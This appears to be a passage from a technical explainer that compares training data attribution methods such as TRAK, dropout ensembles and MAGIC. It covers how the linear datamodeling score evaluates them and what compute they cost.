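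Searching the training data for similar text takes much less compute than attribution, but it may miss the examples that most affect the model's answers. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested this on 50 facts that a language model had learned during fine-tuning. For each fact, they removed the 500 examples that their attribution method ranked highest and fine-tuned the model again, then did the same with a keyword search. Only the removals based on attribution changed the model's answers significantly. Removing the examples that stated the facts had less effect than removing those chosen by attribution.

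Attributions from a single model are noisy because two models trained on the same data can give different answers. Averaging over several models reduces this noise, according to the earlier formula for noisy estimates.

### How LDS scores an attribution

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which tests whether attributions predict what happens when the training data changes. For one output, the test has four steps:

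1. Draw random subsets of the training data. Park and colleagues drew 100, each with half the examples.
2. Train new models on each subset and measure the output, for example how strongly they favour the correct label. Park and colleagues trained five models per subset and averaged them.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs.

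LDS is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Suppose a method gives examples A, B, C and D the scores 3, 1, −1 and 0. It predicts 4 for a model trained on A and B, 3 for A and D, and 0 for B and C. If the model trained on A and D actually has the highest output and the one trained on B and C has the lowest, the LDS is 0.5. Researchers average the LDS over many outputs.

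Adding up attribution scores can miss joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a behaviour appears only if the training data includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. The four groups matter equally, so a reasonable method gives them equal scores. It then predicts the same output for any two groups, even though groups 1 and 3 produce the behaviour and groups 1 and 2 don't.

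### TRAK with one model and with a hundred

Before TRAK, researchers mostly had to choose between comparing gradients from one or a few models, which gave low LDS, and retraining thousands of models. TRAK used gradients and averaged over a moderate number of models.

TRAK first computes the gradient of the model's output for each training example. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It then treats the shortened gradients as the inputs to a logistic regression, a simple model for which statisticians have a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. In simplified form, the score of training example i is:

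φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

φ is the shortened gradient for the output being explained, φᵢ is the one for training example i, and Φ contains those for all the training examples. The middle term gives less weight to directions that many examples share. pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example i. Examples with a high pᵢ get low scores because the model has already learned them well. TRAK repeats this with several models, each trained on a different random part of the data. It averages each of the two factors across the models, then multiplies the averages. On tasks with many classes, it also sets small scores to zero.

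Averaging over more models raised TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2, a set of small pictures of cats and dogs, from 0.096 with one model to 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. Comparing TRAK with 100 models against an older method with one therefore wouldn't show which method is better.

The result for one model is closer to a matched comparison. TRAK scored 0.096, higher than every earlier gradient method that Park and colleagues tested, even though they averaged several of those methods over more than one model. The test may still favour TRAK, because they designed the method using CIFAR-2 as their main test.

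The table shows LDS, with the number of trained models in brackets. TracIn multiplies gradients from several points in training without the regression step. Datamodels fits attribution scores directly to the outputs of retrained models. CIFAR-10 has pictures in ten classes and ImageNet in a thousand. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Data | TRAK | TracIn | Datamodels |
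|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.145 (30,000) |

TRAK and TracIn use the same number of models only in the CIFAR-10 row, where TRAK took 20 minutes on one GPU and TracIn took 60. On QNLI and ImageNet, TRAK had 10 and 100 times as many models as TracIn, so those rows exaggerate its advantage by an unknown amount. The datamodels method can outperform TRAK if it uses even more models.

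Two further experiments, each holding the number of models fixed, support TRAK's design. The middle term of its formula takes little compute, but removing it lowered TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.056. With 100 models, TRAK scored 0.589 on QNLI using gradients for all parameters and 0.195 using gradients for only the last layer. The last-layer version is nearly the same as the influence functions that Park and colleagues tested, an older method that estimates the effect of giving an example slightly more weight.

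Methods that use the same number of trained models can still use very different amounts of compute. On CIFAR-10, influence functions needed only one model but took 20,000 minutes because they repeated a long calculation for every output.

### Training, storage and queries

*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the resources needed for averaging into those used to train the models, store them, and compute attributions afterwards. In the earlier worked example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, and collecting its gradients took the same amount. Averaging over ten models multiplies both by ten. Each query then takes 31 units of compute instead of 4, because every model needs a forward and a backward pass over the answer.

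Ten such models take up 160 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The shortened gradients need far more space, about 8 terabytes per model if each training example has 1,000 tokens and each shortened gradient has 4,096 numbers. Deng and colleagues count only parameters as storage, so their figures leave out the gradients.

Their main proposal reduces training by using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Each trained model supplies many slightly different versions, one for each random pattern, or mask, of switched-off parts. In three of four tests with TRAK, five models with dropout had a higher LDS than 25 independently trained models, with 80% less training. In the fourth test, on music generation, one model with dropout did better than ten without it.

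Each additional version also gets a new random matrix for shortening the gradients, and this simpler change accounts for part of the benefit. Deng and colleagues tested it alone on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table shows the LDS from that test.

| Trained models | One version of each | 25 new random matrices | 25 dropout masks and matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.316 |
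| 3 | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.413 | 0.502 |

With five models, the new matrices account for about 60% of the gain. One model with 25 masks scored higher than five models with one version each.

Whether dropout saves compute overall depends on how long training takes. On MNIST, each model trained for 100 rounds on half the data, so training used most of the compute. Five models with 25 dropout masks each would take about 70% less compute than 25 independent models, even though they need five times as many gradient calculations.

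A large language model may see most of its data only once, in which case collecting its gradients once takes about as much compute as training it. If a training run and a gradient collection take 1 unit each, 25 independent models take 50 units. Dropout needs a gradient collection for every mask, so five models take 55 units with ten masks each and 130 with 25 masks each. Dropout could then use more compute than the models it replaces, although the largest network in these experiments had only 13 million parameters and nobody has shown how many masks a large one would need.

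A variant for TRAK avoids most of this by using the masks only to calculate the probabilities pᵢ, which needs no backward pass. It had a similar LDS and cut the time spent after training by about half. In the language-model example, five models with ten masks each would take 25 units. But it needs more memory. On MNIST with 25 masks, its peak memory use was 14 times that of ordinary dropout.

Deng and colleagues also tried LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On the music task, one base model with three LoRA versions had about the same LDS as five independent models. The LoRA setup needed 78% less training time, 61% less time after training and 80% less parameter storage.

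Using several checkpoints from each training run also reduces the training needed. Park and colleagues found that 100 checkpoints from ten runs scored 0.350 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.355 for the final checkpoints of 100 runs. This cuts training by 90% but requires just as many gradient calculations.

Averaging different attribution methods is less reliable. In *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), adding several measures that take little compute, such as image similarity, to the main method raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.801 on one set of images but lowered it on two others.

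### Predicting what more models would add

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, showed in November how to predict a large ensemble's LDS from a small one. They call each attribution in the average a member. If c is the ratio of noise to signal in one member's predictions, the score with E members is approximately:

L / √(1 + c/E)

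where L is the score that an unlimited number of members would reach. Differences between members show how large c is, so two members can be enough to estimate it. Forecasts from two members were within 0.008 of the measured scores on CIFAR-10, QNLI and a set of Wikipedia articles. The exception was TRAK with one model per member on CIFAR-10, which was noisy enough to need five.

The formula also fits TRAK's results from 2023. Fitting it to the CIFAR-2 scores for 1 and 100 models gives a c of about 39 and an L of about 0.61. It then predicts a score of 0.205 for five models, close to the published 0.203. For 200 models it predicts about 0.56, so training another hundred would add only 0.04. A developer can use this forecast to decide when to stop training more models, but getting the better attributions still requires training them.

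A single TRAK member can combine k models, so E members need k × E trained models. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues tested members with 1, 10 and 20 models. Two members with 20 models each take 40 training runs, compared with two runs for a method that uses one model per member. On a graph of LDS against the number of members, one method could therefore have used twenty times as much training as another at the same point.

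### What it costs to test an attribution

Testing an attribution method can take more training than using it. In the TRAK experiments, LDS required 500 retrained models, while TRAK used 20 on CIFAR-10. Researchers can reuse the retrained models to test other methods, but the initial training can still take a lot of compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example, training 500 models on half the data would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 250 times the compute for the original model.

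Retraining each subset only a few times also makes every method look worse than it is, because randomness in the new models hides part of the data's effect. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimated that this randomness had 3.4 times the variance of the effect being measured. Even perfect predictions would correlate with the measured outputs at only about 0.77 with five retrainings per subset, and about 0.48 with one. Consistent with this, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) found that several methods scored higher when each subset had more retrainings. LDS scores from studies with different numbers of retrainings are not comparable, though rankings within one study should mostly hold.

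Vary and colleagues reduce the compute needed by estimating the randomness and correcting for it. With two retrainings per subset, they reproduced the usual five-retraining score just as accurately, using two to five times fewer models. Another correction, for a bias that arises with few subsets, made results from 32 subsets as accurate as those from 96. They also published their retrained models' outputs, including those of 12,000 models for CIFAR-10, so other researchers can test new methods on the same tasks without repeating the training.

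*Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, offers a substitute test for models too large to retrain many times. The test measures how well a method finds training examples that logically imply an invented fact. It takes far less compute than retraining, but the fact-removal experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that examples that state a fact aren't always the ones that made the model learn it. A method could therefore do well on this test and badly on the retraining test.

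### High scores from a single model

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gets very high LDS scores from a single model. It fixes all the random choices in training and calculates how the output would change if each training example counted slightly more or less. To do this, it works backwards through every training step, adding up each example's effect on the final result. With a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. On a 2-billion-parameter language model, it scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

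These scores don't show that averaging was unnecessary, because MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data and the same random choices, while TRAK predicts how new models would turn out on average. MAGIC is suited to investigating why a deployed model misbehaved. The average is more useful for deciding which data to leave out of the next model, and getting it from MAGIC still requires averaging over several training runs.

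MAGIC also has to repeat its calculation for every query, and each calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. TRAK's compute hardly grows with the number of queries. For one query on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, so TRAK would become the faster method at between 20 and 100 queries. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and it works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on training, which sometimes requires developers to alter the training procedure.

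Chen and colleagues reduced the compute needed for many queries by running MAGIC's backward calculation on mixtures of queries, then estimating each query's attributions from the results. They proposed two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to recover the attribution scores themselves, which gives more weight to queries with large scores. SPELL treats all queries equally and is designed to achieve a high LDS. The table shows results for 500 CIFAR-10 queries with 1% of the data removed. The error is the distance from MAGIC's scores, as a share of their overall size.

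| Method | Backward calculations | Error | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 50 single queries, used to estimate the rest | 50 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 |

The comparisons at 50 calculations are well matched because all four methods also use the same kind of extra forward pass. The ranking still depends on the goal, with MAGE best at recovering the scores and SPELL best at predicting the effect of removing data. A developer investigating only 50 outputs would do better to use MAGIC on each, which would give an LDS of about 0.9, compared with 0.34 when the same compute is spread over 500 outputs.

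Chen and colleagues didn't include TRAK, so their results don't show which method is better for 500 queries at equal compute. Fifty backward calculations take about as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs, which would be enough to train a large TRAK ensemble. A fair test would also require choosing between predicting one model's behaviour and predicting the average across models.

### Averaging over altered inputs

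Input attribution estimates how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, affected the output. A common method takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input, but these gradients can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this variation by adding random noise to each of several copies of the input and averaging their gradients.

Each copy needs one forward and one backward pass, or 3 units in the worked example. Fifty copies take 150 units, about a forty-millionth of the compute for training one more model. But that is 50 times as much compute as a single gradient, so SmoothGrad should be compared with other methods that use 50 passes, such as integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. More copies can't remove errors that come from the model itself, because every copy runs through the same parameters.
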